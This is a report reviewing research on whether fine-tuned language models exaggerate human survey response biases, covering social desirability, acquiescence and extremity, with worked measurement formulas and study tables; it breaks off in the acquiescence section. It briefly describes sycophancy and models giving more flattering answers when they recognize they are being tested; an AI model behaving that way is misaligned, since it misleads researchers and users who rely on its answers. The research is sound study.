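# Why fine-tuned language models exaggerate human response biases instead of merely copying them

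## What are response biases, and what would count as exaggerating them?

A response bias is a systematic tendency in survey answers caused by the wording of a question, or by how an answer looks, rather than by what the respondent thinks. Survey researchers have documented many of these biases in people. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, and extremity bias is the tendency to choose the end points of a rating scale.

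Social scientists now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as stand-ins for human respondents. Some of these models show human response biases more strongly than people do, even though they learn from text that people wrote and so might be expected to show the biases at roughly human strength. A suspected cause is the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The evidence for this is fairly strong for social desirability, but it is mixed for extremity and mostly points the other way for acquiescence.

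Where exaggeration does occur, it has three main candidate causes. The extra training may magnify the tastes of the people whose judgments steer it. The reward model, a second model that scores answers in those people's place, may add preferences that none of them had. Or the training may reduce variety, so that a model gives its most likely answer nearly every time, even if it originally favored that answer only slightly. Researchers call this mode collapse. Weighing these candidates requires specifying which of several meanings of "exaggerates" is intended, because a model can exaggerate a bias in one sense while doing the reverse in another.

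### The biases in people

Social desirability bias is probably the most familiar of the three. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, respondents understate their drinking, drug use, tax evasion and racial bias, and overstate their churchgoing, charitable giving and likelihood of voting. The effect can be larger when an interviewer is present. Psychologists also use the Marlowe-Crowne scale to detect this bias, and a short form of it appears in *Personality Development during Teacher Preparation*. Respondents mark statements true or false, including "I never hesitate to go out of my way to help someone in trouble." Hardly anyone can truthfully say this, so answering "true" adds a point to the respondent's social desirability score.

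For the size of the effect, a good source is people who answer the same questions twice, once with nothing at stake and once with a lot. Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025), in *Testing personality in student selection*, did this with 448 applicants for teacher training in Austria. The applicants filled in a personality questionnaire in a voluntary online study, and later met the same items in their admission exam. Their average for emotional stability rose from 3.48 to 3.97 on a five-point scale. Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness rose too, but only by 0.11 to 0.14 of a point. (Those averages already stood above 4, which left less room to climb.)

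The paper gives the rise in emotional stability as an effect size of about 0.9, which is the average change divided by the spread of the individual changes. Studies of language models more often use the human standard deviation (human SD), the spread of scores among people. Applicants' low-stakes scores had a standard deviation of 0.67, so a rise of 0.49 is roughly 0.7 human SD. The other four traits moved by 0.2 to 0.3 human SD. If a model's answers were one human SD more flattering than people's, that would be a bigger shift than applicants showed when a university place depended on their answers.

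Acquiescence is a problem for any questionnaire in the agree-disagree format. Pew Research Center notes that less educated and less informed respondents agree more readily, and that an interviewer's presence again strengthens the effect. The usual remedy is to offer a choice between two opposed statements. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reverses this remedy to test whether models show the bias. One of its original questions asks whether the United States is more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The altered version begins "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now" and offers only yes and no.

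That wording invites a yes and also hints at what the questioner believes. Going along with a belief the user has stated or implied is sycophancy, a well-known fault of chatbots. Sycophancy can look the same as acquiescence in a written answer, but a purely acquiescent respondent agrees with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", even though nobody has expressed a view on either.

Extremity bias is a tendency to choose extreme answers in either direction. PISA, the international survey of 15-year-old students, includes the statement "I get very tense when I have to do Mathematics homework", with four answers from strongly agree to strongly disagree. Two equally anxious students may answer differently because one of them tends to choose the extreme answers. Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2026), in *How Extreme Is It Anyways?*, looked for this tendency in 1,457 PISA datasets,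 each covering one scale in one country in one year. They fitted statistical models with and without a separate dimension for extreme responding. When they compared all the models together, the one without this dimension was not the best in any dataset.

So the habit is very common, at least among teenagers in a low-stakes school survey. But Schoenmakers and colleagues point out that it has no neutral point, so nobody can say how many end-point answers an unbiased person would give. Statistical methods can only show that some people give more than others. Levels also vary between cultures. *Cultural Bias in Parent Reports* cites a finding that respondents from more collectivist settings answered more extremely than those from individualist ones. Calling a model "too extreme" therefore always requires a comparison group, and the choice of group can change the conclusion.

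### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, so it tends to continue a question rather than answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies the correct answer, George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and, some lines later, the Gregorian calendar. Its training does not particularly favor stopping at the answer.

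Developers start to fix this with supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts and example answers, and train the model to make those answers more probable. After this stage, the model replies in the expected format and generally follows instructions. It is still learning to imitate, so its habits will tend to follow those of the people or models that wrote the examples.

Preference tuning works from comparisons instead. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model then learns, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, to give answers scores that reflect such choices. In the standard formulation, if r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers,

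probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, raters are equally likely to choose either answer. A gap of 1 in A's favor means that they choose A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The formula doesn't account for why raters choose an answer. If they consistently favor something unrelated to the quality they are supposed to judge, such as a warm or confident tone, the scores will reflect that preference too.

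In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore charge a cost for moving away from the starting model, the KL penalty, and training maximizes

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

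where the weight β sets the price of moving. A small β means strong optimization, which can turn a slight preference in the scores into a marked one in the answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets by without the separate reward model, thanks to a piece of algebra. The penalized problem has an exact solution, and at that solution the reward of any answer equals

β × log(its probability under the tuned model / its probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

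That last term is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. DPO substitutes the remaining expression for r in the rater formula and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices. The model can still pick up the raters' tastes, but there is no separate reward model to add its own errors. DPO therefore helps tell explanations apart, because an exaggeration that appears after it cannot come from a faulty reward model unless such a model helped label the training data.

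Publicly released models have usually been through several of these stages. Lambert describes modern practice as supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. In this report, "tuned model" means any base model trained further, by any method, to act as an assistant. A difference between a base model and its tuned version therefore shows the combined effect of all the further training, and attributing that effect to one stage requires a more careful experiment.

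### Exaggerated compared with what?

The simplest comparison is with the human average. Researchers can give the same questionnaire to a model and a large group of people, then express the difference between the means in human standard deviations. A second comparison is with the human shift, which is how far people's answers move when the wording or setting changes. Researchers can make the same change for the model and compare the two shifts. The third comparison is with the base model, and it is the only one that gives direct evidence about what tuning did.

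These comparisons can give different results. A tuned model might score 4.6 for emotional stability both when the prompt describes an anonymous survey and when it describes an admission exam. Compared with the Austrian applicants' low-stakes answers, that score is about 1.7 human SDs too flattering. But the applicants' scores shifted by half a point between the settings and the model's did not change, so by that measure the model is less biased than people. If the base model also scores 4.6, tuning did not exaggerate the bias at all. A paper that reported only one of these comparisons could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on which one it chose.

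Each baseline also has weaknesses. The human average depends on which people are sampled, and people who apply to become teachers are not a random sample. It also relies on self-reports, in which people may flatter themselves somewhat even when nothing is at stake.

Tjuatja and colleagues built 2,578 question pairs, 176 of them for acquiescence, and collected 50 answers per question from each of nine models. For acquiescence, they counted how many more times a model chose the agreeing option in the altered version than the matching option in the original, and tested whether the average change differed from zero. This test shows whether a model shifts in the same direction as people, but not whether it shifts further. They note that earlier studies of people generally paid little attention to the size of these effects, so the claim that a model shows a larger wording effect than humans often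 can't be checked. The applicants' before-and-after scores are valuable partly because they do include the size of the shift.

Comparisons with the base model need care for a different reason, which is that a tuned model can predict people less well without exaggerating their biases. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the broadest evidence here. It assembled transcripts of behavioral experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well models predicted what each participant did. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better than its tuned counterpart. The average loss was small (an effect size of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models) but consistent across three model families. This doesn't prove exaggeration, because a tuned model will predict people worse than before whether it has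 doubled a human bias or lost it altogether. Binz and colleagues suggest that the loss of bias may be happening in reasoning tasks, where training for correct answers could overwrite human shortcuts that the base model had learned.

### Separating yes-saying from self-flattery

A model that agrees strongly with "I keep my cool" might be presenting itself as calm, or it might agree with everything. A single item cannot distinguish the two, so personality questionnaires mix forward-keyed items, where agreement means more of the trait, with reverse-keyed items, where agreement means less. On a scale for neuroticism, the tendency towards worry and distress, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed.

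Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this design into a small measurement model, which they apply to 56 tuned models. Each answer is a sum:

response = midpoint + key × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The key is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait is the respondent's standing on the scale. The bias is a tendency to agree (or, if negative, to disagree) that is the same for every item. The noise is the variation specific to each answer, and it should average to about zero over many items.

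Now take the average answer to each kind of item. With the key at +1 the midpoints cancel, which leaves

forward mean = trait + bias

With the key at −1 the trait changes sign:

reverse mean = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias and leaves twice the trait minus twice the midpoint. Adding them removes the trait and leaves twice the midpoint plus twice the bias. Rearranged, this gives both estimates:

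trait = midpoint + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − midpoint

The formulas here use the means of the raw answers. Researchers normally flip reverse-keyed answers before scoring a questionnaire (a 5 becomes a 1, for example), but the formulas give meaningless results on flipped answers.

On a neuroticism scale that runs from 1 to 5, with its midpoint at 3, one respondent averages 2.0 on the forward items and 4.4 on the reverse items. The trait estimate is 3 + (2.0 − 4.4)/2 = 1.8 and the bias estimate is (2.0 + 4.4)/2 − 3 = 0.2. This respondent denies worrying and claims to keep cool, which makes a flattering profile, and leans only slightly towards yes. Another respondent averages 4.0 on both kinds of item. The trait estimate is 3.0, the midpoint, and the bias estimate is 1.0, so this pattern is pure yes-saying.

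| | Flattering profile | Pure yes-saying |
|---|---|---|
| Forward mean | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Reverse mean | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Trait estimate | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Bias estimate | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Neuroticism score from forward items alone | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Neuroticism score from reverse items alone, after flipping | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The last two rows show the problem with a one-sided questionnaire. The yes-sayer looks quite neurotic on the forward items alone and quite calm on the reverse items alone, but the evidence supports neither conclusion. The gap between the two scores is always twice the bias.

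Social desirability affects the trait estimate because which answer is flattering depends on what the item says. Someone who wants to look good by seeming calm disagrees with "I worry about things" and agrees with "I keep my cool", so the two means move apart, as they would for someone who really is calm. Acquiescence doesn't depend on content, so it moves both means in the same direction and affects the bias estimate.

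The decomposition can show that a respondent isn't yes-saying, but it can't show that one is giving flattering answers. A calm person answering honestly and an anxious person lying would both get a neuroticism estimate of 1.8. Because the flattery appears in the trait estimate, a study that looks only at the bias estimate will miss social desirability, however strong it is. With people, researchers can test for it by changing the stakes, as the Austrian study did. A model's "true" neuroticism may not be a meaningful quantity, so the test is instead whether its profile is more flattering than people's or the base model's, and whether the profile changes when the prompt suggests that somebody is judging.

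Balanced keying only roughly separates yes-saying from real agreement, according to *Measuring single constructs by single items*, because a clean separation would need forward and reverse items to provoke equal amounts of yes-saying. Reverse items often contain a "not", and people may acquiesce slightly differently to negated statements.

The equation has no term for extremity. A respondent who answers 3 every time and one who alternates between 1 and 5 have the same means, so the equation gives them the same trait and the same bias. Telling them apart requires counting their end-point answers. Extremity can also look like flattery. A mildly calm respondent might answer 2 to the forward items and 4 to the reverse ones, for a trait estimate of 2.0. An equally calm respondent who prefers end-point answers would choose 1 and 5, for an estimate of 1.0.

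### Getting an answer out of a model

People answer by ticking a box, but with a model, the researcher has to decide what counts as its answer. The two basic methods are to let the model write an answer, once or many times, and to read off the probability it assigns to each option.

Suppose a model gives the options 1 to 5 probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25%. If the researcher always takes the most likely answer (the "temperature zero" setting), the model answers 4 every time and never chooses 1 or 5. If the researcher instead samples at temperature 1, which follows the model's own probabilities, about 30% of the answers are 1 or 5, and the average falls from 4 to 3.7. Both methods are valid, but a study of extreme responding would reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on which it used.

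The probabilities a model assigns to the first word of a reply do not always match what it goes on to write. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of extracting answers from ten tuned models, across 32 million simulated responses to political surveys. On two German election surveys, forcing the model to write one of the valid options predicted real respondents' votes much better than reading first-word probabilities did, by more than 0.2 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. The study also reversed the order of the options and swapped full-text options for lettered ones. Among the larger models, agreement between these versions was 0.74 for forced choice and 0.27 for first-word probabilities, where 1 is perfect agreement. The lower figure suggests that an option's position or letter had a substantial effect on which one was chosen.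 The study simulated particular voters and did not test for response bias, but a preference for option A is easy to mistake for a preference for "strongly agree" when "strongly agree" is always option A.

Base models and tuned models often get different prompts, so part of any difference between their answers may come from the prompt rather than the training. A tuned model takes instructions in a chat format and will usually comply with "answer with a number from 1 to 5". A base model continues the text it is given, so it may respond to that instruction by writing another one. To get a usable answer, researchers typically write the questionnaire as a text that stops where the answer belongs. They sometimes include a few completed examples first, which can themselves skew the result.

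Base and tuned models also differ in whose answer they give. A base model's reply to "I keep my cool" is a guess at what comes next in a document of that kind, whoever its author might be. The tuned model mostly replies as the assistant its developers trained it to be. Binz and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by measuring the probability that each model gives to a real participant's choice, within a written record of the experiment, instead of asking the models to answer. The advantage of base models held up when the researchers varied the prompt format. Studies that give a questionnaire to both kinds of model are harder to do well, because their comparisons depend on how carefully they match the prompts.

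## Do tuned models give more flattering answers than people and than base models?

Tuned models usually give more flattering answers than both people and base models, although there is less evidence for this than the number of papers on the subject suggests. Two studies compared tuned models with their base models, and both found that tuning made questionnaire answers more flattering overall. In a third study, three tuned models chose socially approved answers to political questions more often than American survey respondents did. All three studies build on the same earlier result, which did not compare tuned models with either people or base models.

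### A shift that grows with the number of questions

That earlier result comes from *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, by Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024). They gave eight models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People generally prefer to score low on neuroticism and high on the other four.

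The models rated each item from 1 to 5. The researchers varied how many items a model saw at once, from one to 20, and started a new session for every batch so that nothing carried over. A single statement about liking parties could come from anywhere, but 20 such statements together are recognizably a personality test. They ran each condition 30 times, and GPT-4's scores moved like this:

| Trait | One item at a time | 20 items at a time | Change in human SDs |
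|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | up 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | up 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | up 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | up 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | down 1.11 |

On average GPT-4 moved 0.82 points, or 1.20 human SD, toward the desirable ends. The other seven models moved the same way, most of them much less. The comparison across models uses batches of one and ten, so GPT-4's figure is slightly lower here:

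| Model | Average shift in points | Average shift in human SDs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Within each family, the larger or newer model shifted more. Rewording the items, shuffling their order and changing the temperature made little difference to GPT-4's shift.

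Two of the researchers, Johannes Eichstaedt and Aadesh Salecha, told Dolan (2025), in *Scientists shocked to find AI’s social desirability bias “exceeds typical human standards”*, that the effect was like an average person suddenly reaching the 90th percentile for extraversion. This roughly matches GPT-4's average shift of 1.20 SD, which would move an average person to about the 88th percentile. The shift for extraversion was smaller, at 0.89 SD, which would move that person to about the 81st percentile.

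The shift clearly "exceeds human standards" in four of the eight models. When the stakes rose, the Austrian applicants for teacher training moved by roughly a third of a human SD, averaged over the five traits. Those four models moved further than that, two moved about as far and two moved less. The comparison is loose because the applicants faced higher stakes, while the models only faced more questions.

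A bigger limitation is that a shift within a model doesn't show how flattering its answers are compared with people's. Reversing GPT-4's neuroticism scores gives an emotional stability of 3.13 when it answered one item at a time and 3.98 when it answered 20 at a time. The Austrian applicants scored 3.48 at low stakes and 3.97 at high stakes. The questionnaires differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that GPT-4's answers were less flattering than the low-stakes applicants' with one item at a time and about as flattering as the high-stakes applicants' with 20.

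### What happens when a model recognizes the test

Salecha and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify the type of survey they were answering. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. Models that recognized the survey more often tended to shift their answers more, but not consistently, since PaLM 2 recognized it more often than GPT-3.5 and shifted less.

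A correlation across a handful of models can't show that recognizing a survey causes the shift, since newer models may do more of both. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4 in the prompt that it was taking a Big Five survey. Even when it saw only one item, its answers became more flattering, and they shifted about as much as when it saw five items without being told.

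So the context does affect the answers, but this doesn't require anything like a wish to impress. A model's training text presumably includes personality tests that people filled in, and people tend to flatter themselves on such tests. A model that identifies the context could just be continuing the text in the usual way, in which case a base model should show the shift too. Salecha and colleagues tested no base models, so they couldn't check this. They mentioned preference tuning only as a topic for future research, and in the interview Eichstaedt and Salecha again said that nobody yet knew which stage of training amplifies the bias.

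### How much of the shift is yes-saying?

Salecha and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was merely agreeing more readily as it saw more items. They gave it one version of the questionnaire with only forward-keyed items and another with only reverse-keyed items, which they wrote using negations. The shift was 1.15 human standard deviations in the forward-keyed version and 0.54 in the reverse-keyed version.

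If flattery and agreement simply add up, these two figures are enough to separate them, because agreement counts against the trait on reversed items:

forward shift = flattery + agreement = 1.15

reversed shift = flattery − agreement = 0.54

Averaging the two gives about 0.85 SD of flattery, and half the difference gives about 0.3 SD of agreement. For neuroticism, saying yes is unflattering, so agreement has the opposite effect, but it still cancels in the average. This arithmetic is not in the paper, which concludes only that agreement can't explain the whole effect.

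The estimate of 0.85 SD is rough, and the adding-up assumption may not hold. The standard questionnaire mixes both kinds of item, so its shift should fall between 0.54 and 1.15, but it was 1.22. The negated wording may have made the reversed items harder to answer consistently or to recognize as part of a familiar test. Either problem would make the reversed version understate the flattery. Most of GPT-4's shift therefore seems to be flattery rather than agreement, and 0.85 SD is more likely too low than too high.

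### Tuned models against their own base models

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six small open base models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families with their tuned versions. Each model answered a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a self-regulation questionnaire three times under each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

The tuned models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, all in the flattering direction. Extraversion did not change reliably. Conscientiousness shifted slightly in the unflattering direction, but the shift was not statistically significant.

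The size of these differences is less clear than the paper suggests. Han and colleagues write that tuned models sit about 1.5 SD higher in openness, half an SD higher in agreeableness and 1 SD lower in neuroticism. But those numbers closely follow the coefficients of a logistic regression (1.48, 0.74 and −1.20). The regression used trait scores to predict whether a model was base or tuned, which is the opposite direction from the one the sentence implies. A coefficient of 1.48 means that a one-SD increase in openness, with the other traits held constant, multiplies the odds that the model is tuned by e^1.48, or about 4.4.

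The "1.5 SD" is a logistic coefficient, not a difference between two averages. A logistic coefficient can grow without limit as two groups become easier to tell apart, whereas the averages of two equally large groups can differ by at most two SDs of their combined scores. The SD here also measures the spread among the models' scores, not among people's, so the figure can't be compared with the 1.20 human SD that Salecha and colleagues report for GPT-4. The direction of the three changes is sound, but their size in human terms is unknown.

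The paper also gives two sets of figures for how much tuning reduced the variability of answers. The introduction reports drops of 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation, while a figure caption reports 60 to 66% across traits. The caption refers to the median absolute deviation, and the introduction may use a different measure, but the paper doesn't reconcile the figures, so neither set is safe to quote alone. A separate test found lower variability in five of the six traits and no significant change in agreeableness. Tuned models clearly answer more consistently, which matters for the mode-collapse explanation.

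Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, made a cleaner comparison by giving four base models and their tuned versions identical prompts, without the formatting that chat models normally receive. They took each model's answer from the probabilities it gave to the numbered options, and averaged over both orders of the scale so that any preference for early or late options would cancel out.

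They looked at three socially approved qualities. Agreeableness came from the Big Five questionnaire, with its five-point scale. Benevolence (caring for the people around you) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) came from a questionnaire on values with a six-point scale. Scores rose after tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.88 points on average:

| Model pair | Benevolence | Universalism | Agreeableness |
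|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.003 | −0.09 | +0.24 |
| Gemma3-4B | +2.22 | +2.14 | +0.76 |
| Gemma3-27B | +1.06 | +0.83 | +0.90 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +1.05 | +1.06 | +0.34 |

"11 of 12" makes the result sound more uniform than it is. Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed on either value, and one of its two rises is only 0.003 points. Gemma3-4B rose by more than two points on both values, while the average over the other pairs is 0.60.

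There is also reason to discount the Gemma3-4B result, because some of its two-point rise may come from the model learning to answer the questionnaire coherently rather than flatteringly. Song and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a model's answers depended on which value an item was about. For the base version of Gemma3-4B the share was 19%, slightly less than the 23% they would expect if the items had been sorted into values at random, so the model was apparently not distinguishing benevolence from power or tradition at all. The base versions of the other three models scored 49 to 50%, so this objection is weaker for them, and two of those three still moved by around a point on both values.

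Both studies show that tuning makes answers more flattering, but neither includes a human baseline for these scores, so they don't show whether tuned models give more flattering answers than people do. The models in all the pairs are also small by current standards, partly because companies rarely release the base versions of their strongest models.

### Does the flattery extend beyond questionnaires?

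In a second test, Song and colleagues gave the same models 104 real questions from chatbot users and advice columns, each with five possible replies. An earlier study had asked 681 people how closely each reply matched their own thinking, and used their answers to link replies to particular values and traits. A model that had really become more benevolent should assign more probability to the benevolent replies.

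Tuning did not make the models' answers more flattering overall. The scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in seven of the 12 comparisons and fell in five, with an average change of zero. Tuning did change which replies the models favored, and these changes were similar across the four model pairs, but they were not consistently related to the changes on the questionnaire.

Part of the reason may be that models can recognize what a questionnaire item measures. The researchers showed models an item and the definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the item measured it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models averaged between 0.69 and 0.83 on the questionnaires and 0.09 on the realistic scenarios. Questionnaire items tend to be obvious. For example, one asks whether the respondent "has a forgiving nature".

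Song and colleagues then rewrote all 84 items from the two questionnaires to make their subject less obvious, changing "Is talkative", for example, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". Tuning raised the share of variation that depended on the value from 42% to 61% with the original values items, but left it at about 45% with the rewritten ones. This suggests that tuning strengthens a model's response to an item's recognizable subject, such as kindness, more than its response to the behavior the item describes.

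The evidence is limited because the test had only four pairs, so its p-value of 0.0625 was the lowest it could produce. The personality items showed no consistent pattern. The experiment supports the recognition account but does not test it directly, because it measures how sharply a model separates one value from another, not how flattering its answers are.

Han and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and behavior. They compared the self-reports of 12 tuned models with their behavior in tasks that tested risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. A tuned model's claim to be agreeable is a poor guide to what it will do, so the shift that tuning produces may largely be limited to how models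 answer questionnaires.

### Tuned models against survey respondents

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, compared models with people directly. For the 5,441 people in their data from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large political survey, they created an equal number of imaginary respondents with a similar mix of traits such as age, race, gender and party. Three tuned models then answered ten survey questions as each imaginary respondent.

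The researchers judged that nine of the questions had a socially desirable answer. For example, they counted "increase" as the desirable answer when asking whether the government should spend more to help people pay for health insurance. Their desirability gap is the share of models' answers that were desirable minus the share of people's answers that were. For questions with an ordered scale, it is the difference between the models' and people's average positions, divided by the scale's length. A positive gap means that the model leaned further toward the desirable answer than people did.

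The average gap was +0.224 for Llama 3.1 8B, +0.117 for Llama 3.1 70B and +0.187 for GPT-4.1-mini. When the question is a simple choice between options, a gap of 0.2 means that the model picked the desirable option 20 percentage points more often than the real respondents did. Any self-flattery by the respondents makes the measured gap smaller.

The gaps behind these averages vary widely. GPT-4.1-mini had a gap of +0.429 on racial diversity but −0.048 on gender roles. Llama 3.1 70B picked the desirable answer on gay marriage less often than people did, with a gap of −0.169. That model tended to favor both extremes over the moderate options, so some of its gaps canceled out.

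The main objection is that the "desirable" answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions. A model that leaned left would show a positive gap even if it had no tendency to give flattering answers. Chapala and colleagues point to two questions that divide left and right only weakly, but GPT-4.1-mini's results on them differ. Its gap was +0.301 on drug addiction and slightly negative on gender roles, as noted above.

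Their test on European data is stronger evidence, because its questions divide left and right less. GPT-4.1-mini answered on behalf of people in the Netherlands, Germany and Britain, using eight questions that have a socially desirable direction. In every country, the gap was positive for all of them except the one on government surveillance. Politics could still explain part of this, and a model may also give the approved answer because it doesn't know what a particular group thinks. But a lean toward approved answers appears in both surveys.

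The researchers tried four changes to the prompt:

- reformulating the question in neutral, third-person terms ("how would this respondent assess...")
- reversing the question's meaning, where that was possible
- priming the model to value logic and objectivity
- adding a preamble that asked for sincerity and promised that nobody would judge the answers

They later tested the third-person framing without the other rewording. The table shows the change in the average absolute gap, so a negative number means the model moved closer to people.

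| Change to the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gap before any change | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Reformulated question | −0.065 | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Third-person framing alone | −0.064 | +0.029 | −0.043 |
| Reversed question (six items only) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Priming for logic | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042 |
| Preamble asking for sincerity | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065 |

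Third-person framing was the most dependable fix, but it removed only about a fifth of the gap for two models and didn't help the third. Chapala and colleagues offer three possible reasons why it helps, though their experiment can't distinguish between them. The model may be less likely to treat the question as an evaluation, it may have less of a user's opinion to go along with, or it may switch from playing a person to predicting one.

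Surveys include assurances like the one in the preamble because they reduce the pressure on people to conform, but this one made GPT-4.1-mini's gap reliably larger. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that telling a model it won't be judged may draw attention to judgment. That would fit with what happened when Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 it was taking a personality test.

### Removing the flattering option

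Another approach is to change the questionnaire so that no answer looks better than another. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built one from pairs of statements that describe different traits but are about equally desirable. Respondents have to say which statement in each pair is more accurate, so they can't endorse everything good.

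They tested nine tuned models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles, first under an instruction to answer as honestly as possible and then under one to make a really good impression. Under each instruction, it rated 60 statements separately and also responded to the same statements in 30 matched pairs. The two statements in each pair differed in desirability by at most 0.18 points on a nine-point scale.

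With separate ratings, the instruction to make a good impression moved all five traits in the flattering direction for all nine models, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With matched pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were significant. Matched pairs also gave somewhat less accurate estimates of the invented people's true profiles, though the correlation stayed above 0.5 for most models. Both declines may be partly due to having 30 answers to analyze instead of 60.

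This shows that models can produce a flattering profile on request and that ordinary rating scales don't prevent this, but not how much models flatter when nobody asks. Okada and colleagues describe the shifts on rating scales as comparable to those of people told to fake, but their human figures come from a meta-analysis of studies that used many different questionnaires. They also express each shift relative to how much the shifts vary between the invented people, not in human SDs, so the sizes aren't comparable with those from Salecha and colleagues. The study didn't include a base model. If base models told to make a good impression shifted just as far, the ability to flatter would owe little to tuning.

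### When the model is describing someone else

Some researchers apply social desirability bias to how models judge other people, not only how they describe themselves. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a model inferred users' Big Five traits from their stated preferences. It correctly identified every user who was high on a trait but only 0 to 40% of those who were low. The paper attributes this to RLHF teaching models to treat low scores as bad. However, a model that labeled nearly every user "high" for any other reason would produce the same pattern.

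*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) audited how three tuned models, each with about seven billion parameters, label texts for social scientists. The models erred in opposite directions. Zephyr missed 72.9% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of inoffensive ones. On hate speech, Mistral wrongly flagged 60.4% of harmless tweets and Qwen2.5 flagged 53.3%. In a set of tweets about abortion, human labelers marked 67.5% as opposed to it, but Zephyr labeled only 27.9% that way and the other two labeled 43.9%, because all three models labeled too many tweets as neutral.

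Kotte treats reluctance to use an ugly label, eagerness to condemn, and avoidance of strong positions as forms of social desirability bias. Each is plausible separately, but together they cover almost any mistake a model could make on a sensitive subject, so the audit is a weak test of whether tuned models have this bias. The three models differ in their base models and training data as well as their tuning, and Kotte does not claim to isolate the cause. The audit is better evidence that tuned models make large, unpredictable errors on sensitive material than that they favor answers that look good.

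## Do tuned models say yes too readily?

Tuned models mostly don't say yes too readily. People tend to agree with questionnaire statements, but tuned models often lean toward disagreement, and the direction varies between models. Only two of the studies below compared tuned models with base models. In both, tuning mostly weakened a lean toward "yes" or produced one toward "no", although the largest Llama 2 models followed leading questions more readily after tuning. These results don't settle whether chatbots agree too readily with their users, because agreeing with a person is different from agreeing with a statement.

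### Leading questions

Tjuatja and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests, in 2023, using the pairs of plain and leading questions described earlier. The leading version always pushes the first answer. The table shows how much more often each Llama 2 model chose that answer when the question pushed it, in percentage points. (The paper defines this change as a difference between two counts out of 50, but one of its figures for another bias is −60, so the published figures must be percentages.)

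| Llama 2 size | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | +1.9 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| 13B | −11.9 | +1.9 (not significant) |
| 70B | +7.3 | +11.1 |

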